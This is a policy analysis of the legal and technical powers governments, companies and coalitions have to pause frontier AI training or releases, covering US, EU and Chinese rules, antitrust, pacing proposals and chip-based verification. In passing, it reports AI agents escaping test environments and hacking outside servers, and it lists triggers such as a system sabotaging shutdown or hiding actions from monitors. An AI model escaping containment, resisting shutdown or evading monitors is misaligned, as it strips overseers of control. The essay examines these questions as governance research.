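The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Sacks said a partner that both sides trusted had found a way round Fable's safeguards that made a "cyber weapon" usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. Outsiders can't tell whether the government stopped a dangerous product or overreacted to an ordinary one without seeing the evidence.

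Access came back after 19 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so the next company has no published rule to follow.

The order shows that Washington can reverse a release within hours, but it had much less effect inside Anthropic. Foreign employees lost access until a second letter, two weeks later, exempted them for Mythos 5, while American staff could keep working. A similar order during a training run would slow a company with many foreign researchers but not stop it. Rozenshtein pointed out that such an order might also lock out some of the people needed to repair the model.

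### Reviews that companies can refuse

The government also tests models before release, but only if the developer agrees. Under Trump's executive order of June 2, a developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order explicitly gives no authority for a compulsory licence (Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)).

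*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that officials finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. The available details come from people who attended the briefings or spoke to those who did. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies should submit models nearly ready to launch, and that open-weight models appear to be left out. During the review, the company's own employees would reportedly have limited access to the model. This would be an unusual federal restriction on internal use, but it would last at most 30 days and apply only to a nearly finished model that the company had chosen to submit.

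Critics call the system voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the June shutdown, OpenAI limited its planned public release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The wide release had to wait for what Axios called a "green light" on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The criticism is persuasive for releases, because a request is hard to refuse when the official making it has just shut down a competitor's product. The Center also worries that a president could use unpublished rules to favour friendly companies. That worry is plausible, since the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

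The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does much of the technical testing. It has voluntary agreements with the main developers to test models for hacking, biological and chemical risks before release (Davis Wright Tremaine (2026)), but it can't restrict a model, whatever it finds.

In an emergency, a president might try the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law for directing private industry. President Biden set a precedent for demanding information under the Act when he used it to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests. Using it to stop a training run would be much harder to defend, because Congress designed its main powers for steel mills and tank factories, as the legal publication Lawfare explained. A second Lawfare analysis found it easy to dismiss the other two laws that might let a president require vetting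 of new models. When the first analysis appeared, the Act had been extended only through September 2026, so a president can use it now only if Congress has renewed it.

### California, New York and Illinois

The main binding American rules written for frontier developers are state laws, which mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, places its strictest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

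New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same revenue threshold. Companies will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines for later violations reach $3 million. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

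None of these laws lets a state halt a training run or withdraw a model because it is dangerous. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped it. The fines are also tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic was earning $65 billion a year in August, so a $1 million fine would equal about eight minutes of its revenue.

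SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its own published framework, which could matter more than the law's fines suggest. If the framework includes a promise to stop training under certain conditions, California can punish the company for continuing when those conditions are met. This gives companies slightly more reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less.

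The Trump administration opposes having differing state rules on AI. It issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). A president can't repeal a state law by order, but Congress can override one. A draft Senate bill from September would have done so while letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

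### The European Commission

The European Commission has clearer legal power over releases than any American agency. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include Claude, GPT and Gemini. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). If Anthropic earned revenue at its August pace for a full year, a 3% fine would be nearly $2 billion.

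The Commission can also require a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but only from the European Union, so the developer could keep selling it elsewhere.

The Commission's power over training is much less certain. A developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the Act presumes a "systemic risk". The Commission can therefore learn about a large training run before it finishes. But the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service.

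This exemption could decide the first big case. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and some lawyers argued that the research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, 2026).

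OpenAI has a good argument that the exemption applies to the Hugging Face attack, since it never intended to release the main model involved. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. The agents did attack real servers, but an accidental escape doesn't sound much like such a trial.

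The Commission has a stronger case if the model was already on sale or later went on sale. Under its 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its main pretraining run, and developers have to manage systemic risks throughout that lifecycle. It would be odd if a company could sell a model in Europe but refuse to discuss how the model had behaved in testing.

It is also disputed whether the Act covers models used only inside a company. According to its preamble, a model doesn't count as being on the market if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that helps build next year's product may or may not meet those conditions.

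### China

China has stricter rules than the United States before release, though they mostly concern a model's output. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes the main chatbots. A 2024 technical standard required developers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse. Many of the listed risks concern political content, discrimination or infringement of people's rights. A model could pass by refusing questions on forbidden subjects even if it was very good at breaking into computer networks.

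The measures do not apply to research or to internal use that doesn't serve the public in mainland China, so Chinese developers do not need equivalent approval to train a model. In November the economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of AI systems (ifeng, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, 2026).

Chinese officials probably don't need a new law to stop a company. In November 2020, regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the world's largest, two days before trading was due to begin. The government could presumably also stop a training run at Alibaba or DeepSeek if it knew about it and wanted to. Foreign governments have no such power over Chinese developers, though American chip controls can make their training slower and more expensive.

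### Agreements between companies

Since governments have so little power over training, developers might agree to stop together, but American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its purpose. Customers who lose money from such a deal can sue for three times their losses.

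A company can still slow down alone, but it takes on legal risk if its decision depends on an understanding with rivals. Anthropic's training delay is therefore legally safe. Its June pledge to slow down if every rival does the same is riskier, because a court might read it as an offer.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development was an illegal agreement. Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

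The suit looks weak based on what is public. The subscribers have to prove an agreement, and several executives expressing the same opinion is not an agreement. Google's four releases in seven weeks this autumn won't help their case either. But even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers nervous about letting executives talk to each other.

Altman's view is reasonable for talks about security flaws or common safety tests, because courts generally judge such talks by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Amodei has more reason to worry if the talks turn to how fast companies train models. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. Companies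 that agreed to a joint pause would have to make nearly the same argument.

Trump's signature on the accord does not protect the signatories, who have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, from antitrust liability. The Supreme Court held in 1940, in a case about oil companies, that informal approval by officials does not make a price-fixing scheme legal. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to sue them, but that would not stop private lawsuits. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that ordered every developer to slow down would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree with each other on anything.

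### A dangerous discovery halfway through training

The table applies the four tests to each actor's powers in December 2026.

| Actor | Block training | Block internal use | Block or reverse a release | Demand information or impose fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for published weights | Already has the information |
| White House accord | No | No | No | No |
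| US export controls | No, but can exclude foreign staff | Only for foreign staff | Yes, though the legal basis is disputed | Yes, for breaches of export rules |
| US voluntary review and CAISI | No | Reportedly limits it during a review | Only by request | Only what companies agree to share |
| California now; New York and Illinois from 2027 | No | No | No | Yes |
| European Commission | No clear power | Disputed | Yes, within the EU | Yes |
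| Chinese government, over Chinese companies | No specific rule, but probably in practice | No specific rule, but probably in practice | Yes, except for published weights | Yes |

Suppose a company in San Francisco is halfway through a four-month training run when its staff test the model and discover that it can break into well-defended networks without help. The company's leaders can stop the run that afternoon. Under the accord, the internal team and the board committee should hear about the discovery, but the directors face no penalty under it if they decide to continue.

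California might not learn for months that a company had found a dangerous ability in a test. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly as harm, theft of the weights, loss of control, or deception by the model, so the finding alone wouldn't trigger the 15-day reporting deadline. If the company had promised in its published framework to stop at this point, continuing would break the law, but the state would first have to find out, probably from a whistleblower. The European Commission may know that the run exists because of its size, but the company would answer any questions about the test by citing the research exemption.

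The June order lets the company ask Washington during development whether its model counts as a covered frontier model. If the company says nothing, officials have no routine way of learning what its staff found. If someone tells them, the Commerce Department could send a letter barring foreign employees from the project, but the American employees could still finish the training run.

Suppose the company completes the training, uses the model for two months to help build its successor, and then plans a release. If it volunteers for the full federal review, the government receives the model 30 days before any other outsider. That is still at least four months after the discovery, and the successor may already be in training.

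## Which proposals would move the decision, and could they work?

Outsiders can't reliably stop a training run today, and many of the people who carry out those runs want that to change. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked Washington to back international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need in order to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,300 had signed by the time of a later count by Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*

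The employees wanted governments to prepare ways of slowing AI but did not ask anyone to slow it yet, as thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. In an early tally, roughly 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind had signed. SpaceX's AI staff were notably absent.

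The 1,300 signatories disagree about what should happen next, and not all of them support a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in a "deadly race" and must coordinate to slow down. Gao's colleague Dean Ball did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for doing it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms for a slowdown before the government got involved.

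Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, were unsure how close companies are to automating AI research, but still favoured preparing now with measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small. That seems right, because governments can't build inspection systems during an emergency. But the employees didn't say who should decide to slow down, or when.

### Amodei's tests and waiting periods

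In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models be treated like airliners, which need official approval before they can carry passengers. A government agency or licensed private testers would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. To prevent abuse, the law would confine this power to the four dangers and protect companies from political favouritism.

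In September he added embedded evaluators, who would check whether a company trained and used its models as it claimed. In November he extended the plan to training and internal use. Companies would have to assess the risks before either, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the last of his five rules would allow a model's training or use to be blocked if its abilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

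Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. If a company takes B days to build a model and then waits W days before that model can help build the next, the number of rounds of self-improvement in a year is at most

365/(B + W).

| Time to build each model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 rounds | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
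| 20 days | 18.3 rounds | 10.7 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

A fixed wait therefore matters more as research gets faster. If AI cut the building time to 20 days, a 90-day wait would hold the company to about three rounds a year instead of 18. The wait would not limit how much each model improved on the last, and older models could keep working on the next one in the meantime.

Anthropic's own 14-day wait looks weak by comparison. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. If AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off, as he supposes, six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks. The legal wait that Amodei wants would add 12 to 18 months, enough time for a legislature to act. According to Common Dreams' *As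 Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI still considers it too short, because progress could accelerate dramatically even if every company obeyed. According to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, Amodei replies that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait.

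### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman want to limit how capable AI becomes, whereas Amodei's wait limits how often AI can help improve itself. OpenAI published Altman and Brockman's two principles on November 30. The first is that developers should agree on limits to how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, which they could relax as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold.

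The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Much of today's monitoring relies on reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed that developers stop at an agreed limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to this kind of monitoring.

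This condition is clearer than most because it names something researchers would have to achieve. But Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that exceeded it. An earlier OpenAI proposal for legislation had a similar gap. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), it gave far more detail on how federal law would override state laws than on how to measure risk.

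### What perplexity measures

OpenAI suggests setting the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually came next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = 1/(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two tokens in a text, the product is 1/16 and its square root is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal of that, 4. On average, the model's uncertainty equals that of a choice between four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

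OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity. The table converts its approximate figures, assuming the natural logarithms that are usual in the field.

| OpenAI's models | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A later model that began solving open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
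| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki doesn't know what those abilities will be. Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, made the related point that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. So anyone setting a limit would have to choose a number without knowing what dangers lie just below it.

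Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose one model treats "unhappiness" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/8, while another splits the word into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. Both models give the whole word the same probability (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8), but the first has a perplexity of 8 and the second a perplexity of 2. Measuring per character instead of per token would remove this difference.

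Choosing the test text is a harder problem. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which its rivals can't see. A model trained on similar code would also score better without being more capable in general. An outside tester could run every model on the same secret, newly written text, though companies would still argue about which text was fair.

Perplexity also misses much of what makes recent models capable, because it mainly reflects pretraining. thezvi observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores, although the later model could do far more. OpenAI made most of that progress by training models to reason. A company close to a perplexity limit could stop pretraining and keep improving its model through reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's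 *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Pachocki himself lists most of these weaknesses, and OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity has one important advantage over counting chips or computing operations. If researchers find a more efficient way to pretrain a model, the score improves even though the amount of computing doesn't increase. Perplexity may work better as a warning that new tests are needed than as a legal limit.

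### Who would watch the companies?

Karpf likes the idea of outside oversight but thinks it is a mistake to let AI companies design it. When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he cited the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and backs them with large fines. An evaluator invited by Anthropic has no such power.

Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argued that an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job at the company, while one who earns as much will probably depend on the same funders as Anthropic. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001. He would rather see regulators such as the Federal Trade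 Commission hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

Pay is the easiest part to fix. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, charges them fees, but its examiners work for the government. Fifty AI evaluators paid $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year, or 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its August pace. Legal authority is harder to get, and even that may not be enough. Federal Reserve supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023, but did not make the bank fix them in time.

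Amodei agrees with part of Karpf's criticism. In September he asked governments to require embedded evaluators everywhere, and by November he was proposing a law. He also argued that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime because legislation is slow, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Because the later plan includes a law, Karpf's complaint about voluntary oversight has less force against it. His other complaint, that Anthropic supports only rules that suit it, still needs an answer.

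Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, judged Anthropic by its lobbying. He liked most of Amodei's November essay but objected, Common Dreams reported, that the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophe was imminent. Bullock said Anthropic could prove him wrong by backing a strong bill. Backing one is a better test of sincerity than publishing another essay, and Amodei has said he will make such legislation one of his top priorities.

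Some critics worry more about the officials. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained in Freedom Bunker that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the regulators who would control it. That fear is reasonable after the June shutdown of Fable 5, but the government acted then without a new law. LawAI considers it a serious problem that officials can rely on legally doubtful powers without giving the company due process, and sees this as a reason to legislate. A statute with published tests and a right of appeal would probably leave officials less room for favouritism than they have now.

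Le Pogam also expects large companies to use the rules to keep competitors out. A small company would struggle to pay for the lawyers and testers that Anthropic can afford. Amodei replies that the rules would cover only models above a computing threshold, which start-ups rarely reach. The waiting period might even help companies behind the leader. If it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own waiting period does, a rival that merely caught up could use its new model immediately while the leader waited.

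Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project worry instead that regulators would approve dangerous models by mistake. They argue that nobody can reliably determine what a model might do, so companies could continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval", as quoted by Common Dreams. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly warned in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that companies might do the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. Both concerns are reasonable, but companies already approve their own models with the same imperfect tests.

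### Coordinated pausing

In "Coordinated Pausing" (2023), the governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme that would make one developer's discovery slow down all of them. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of these tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
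3. The other developers hear about the failure and pause related work too.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and developers put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

OpenAI alone paused training in August over Astra's hacking abilities. Under this scheme, Google, Anthropic and Meta would also have paused similar training, and OpenAI would have lost less ground to them. The scheme's main attraction is that a company would lose much less by being honest about such abilities.

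Under this scheme, a company that finds a dangerous ability still has to stop its own best project, so it has a reason to test less thoroughly. A company that would lose less from a pause than its rivals also has a reason to exaggerate what it finds. False alarms would be common too. In the earlier example of five developers, there was a 41% chance that at least one would wrongly judge a safe system dangerous, and one such mistake would stop all five.

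Alaga and Schuett described four versions, in which developers could pause under public pressure alone, sign an agreement, share a single auditor, or follow a legal requirement. A shared auditor would deal with weak testing and exaggeration better than the first two, because one body would apply the same tests to everyone. A legal requirement would also avoid the antitrust problem and bind companies that refused to join. In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published an appeal for something close to the second version, a pacing framework that the companies would negotiate and third parties could verify, but nobody has announced such a framework.

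### The bills in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026).

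Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after certain incidents, such as a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from monitors, or unintended behaviour causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first tell a company to disable one ability or limit access. The company would carry out the order, and officials could check compliance by audit or inspection, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

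Ignoring an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, Reason reported. That is about a ninth of Anthropic's daily revenue at its August pace, which makes it a much more serious threat than California's fines. Thierer doubts that officials could issue an order fast enough to stop a real attack, and thinks they would be far more likely to misuse the power.

The bill also might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, the event that inspired it. According to Anadolu, it applies only to companies that offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved in the attack. The bill's orders would also come after something had gone wrong, so they could help contain an accident but would do little to set the pace of development.

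The FRONTIER Act would intervene earlier. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on the same day with four co-sponsors, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The US House bill, *The FRONTIER Act*, provides for licensed "independent verification organizations", much like the private testers in Amodei's plan. Its computing threshold counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a company couldn't avoid the rules by doing more of its training after that run.

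Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from September, would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. It would settle the decision for American companies, but courts would need a definition of superintelligence, and experts have not yet agreed on one.

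None of these bills has become law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

### Limits on computing

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a limit that is easier to define. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he suggested capping any AI system at 10²⁷ operations in training and 10²⁰ operations a second when running. He wanted the United States and China to adopt the caps and build enforcement into the chips, which could stop working unless their permission was regularly renewed. Developers of AI that was highly autonomous, general and capable would face strict liability, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, and executives could be personally liable. He hoped companies would build specialised tools instead.

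The second cap matters because a finished model can become more capable by using more computing to produce each answer. A system running at the maximum speed would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to use as much computing as the training cap allows.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, set a limit a thousand times lower in its draft international agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those between 10²² and 10²⁴. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the agreement would ban training even that model again. Countries would register every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and move it to a monitored site. They would also restrict research into more efficient training methods. Members could respond to violations with sanctions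 and, if those failed, disable the offender's data centres.

The 16-chip rule makes sense because it is safe to leave such small clusters alone. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves about 40% of that, so sixteen of them would need roughly five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, is less drastic. It describes the United States and China jointly pausing for a couple of years while they build safeguards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor that its members are "not exactly de-growthers". Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* observed that existing models could still drive years of economic growth during the pause, but compared the plan to a fairy tale because it relies on leaders to set politics aside. The comparison is fair given current relations between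 Washington and Beijing, though a serious accident could change them quickly.

| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers a slowdown | Who or what checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement | Left open | Left open | Tools still to be developed | Left open |
| Amodei's plan | Government, with licensed testers | Each new frontier model; failed tests; weak safeguards | Tests and embedded evaluators | Government can block the model |
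| OpenAI's limits | Developers together, with society's input | A capability threshold | Perplexity and other tests | Left open |
| Coordinated pausing | Developers, an auditor or the law | One model fails a test | Shared tests | Public pressure, or penalties in the legal version |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | A serious incident | Audits and inspections | Up to $20 million a day |
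| Aguirre's caps | Governments, led by the US and China | 10²⁷ operations, or 10²⁰ a second | Controls in chips | Chips stop working; liability |
| MIRI's draft | A coalition of countries | 10²⁴ operations | Chip registers and inspectors | Sanctions, then force |

### What inspectors could verify

Chips are the best place to start checking, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones and every large training run needs thousands. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training. Developers would keep a record of every large run, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints on randomly chosen chips matched the declared runs.

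Inspectors wouldn't need to examine many chips. If a secret run used a fraction f of a country's registered chips, a random sample of n would include at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of a country's chips were used in violation of the agreement, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the country had a hundred thousand chips or ten million. The chips would need tamper-resistant software that both governments trusted, and most chips already in use were not designed for this.

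The method also fails for chips that inspectors don't know about. Prosecutors say a Supermicro co-founder helped divert $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At about $40,000 a chip, that would be some 60,000 chips, enough to reach MIRI's limit in about half a day. An agreement would have to begin with a count of existing chips, and each side would suspect the other of hiding some.

Large data centres are hard to hide. Reaching 10²⁷ operations with 100,000 H100s takes about 290 days and 140 megawatts, as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes use. Power companies would notice the demand, and satellite images would show the site. Reaching 10²⁴ operations in a month takes fewer than 1,000 chips and about 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial building could supply. A low limit is therefore much easier to break in secret, though it is much safer if everyone obeys it.

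Inspectors also can't tell from outside whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. They would have to go inside or rely on trusted chips. Even then they could see only the sites they knew about. International inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities for years before the 1991 Gulf War exposed its secret weapons programme. The usual remedy is to let inspectors demand access to suspicious undeclared sites at short notice, which neither the American nor the Chinese government would accept easily.

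Evaluators inside a company can check things that can't be learned from monitoring chips. They could use access logs to see whether employees had used a new model during its waiting period. It would be harder to tell whether the employees had used it for safety work, which Anthropic exempts, or to make the next model more capable, since the same experiment can do both. Evaluators also depend on what the company lets them see. When METR reported on Anthropic's speed of progress in November, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to Freedom Bunker.

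### Better methods weaken the limits

A cap on computing gets weaker every year because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, though the figure could be anywhere from five to 14 months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take an eighth of that in two years and about 10²⁴ in less than seven, few enough for a developer to build it without breaking even MIRI's limit.

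Governments could keep lowering the cap to compensate, but that would bring it closer to what a hidden cluster can reach and gradually outlaw useful models that were once legal. Progress might be slower under a cap, since researchers may need large experiments to find out which methods work. But if AI took over the research, the halving time could become much shorter.

This is why MIRI's draft would restrict the research itself, though that restriction is the hardest part to verify. A better training method can begin as a few pages of mathematics and some experiments on a small cluster, so developing it needs no conspicuous building, and a spy can copy it in seconds. The restriction would also ban some ordinary computer science, because researchers often can't tell beforehand which ideas will make dangerous models cheaper.

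Inspectors would have to rely more on people than on machines, interviewing researchers and protecting those who report violations. This might work fairly well for now at the American companies. More than 1,300 of their employees have asked for the means to slow AI down, and a company that cheated would have to hide it from them. A Chinese researcher who reported a secret state project would take a far greater risk. As AI does more of the research, fewer people will need to know about it, so this check will weaken in both countries.
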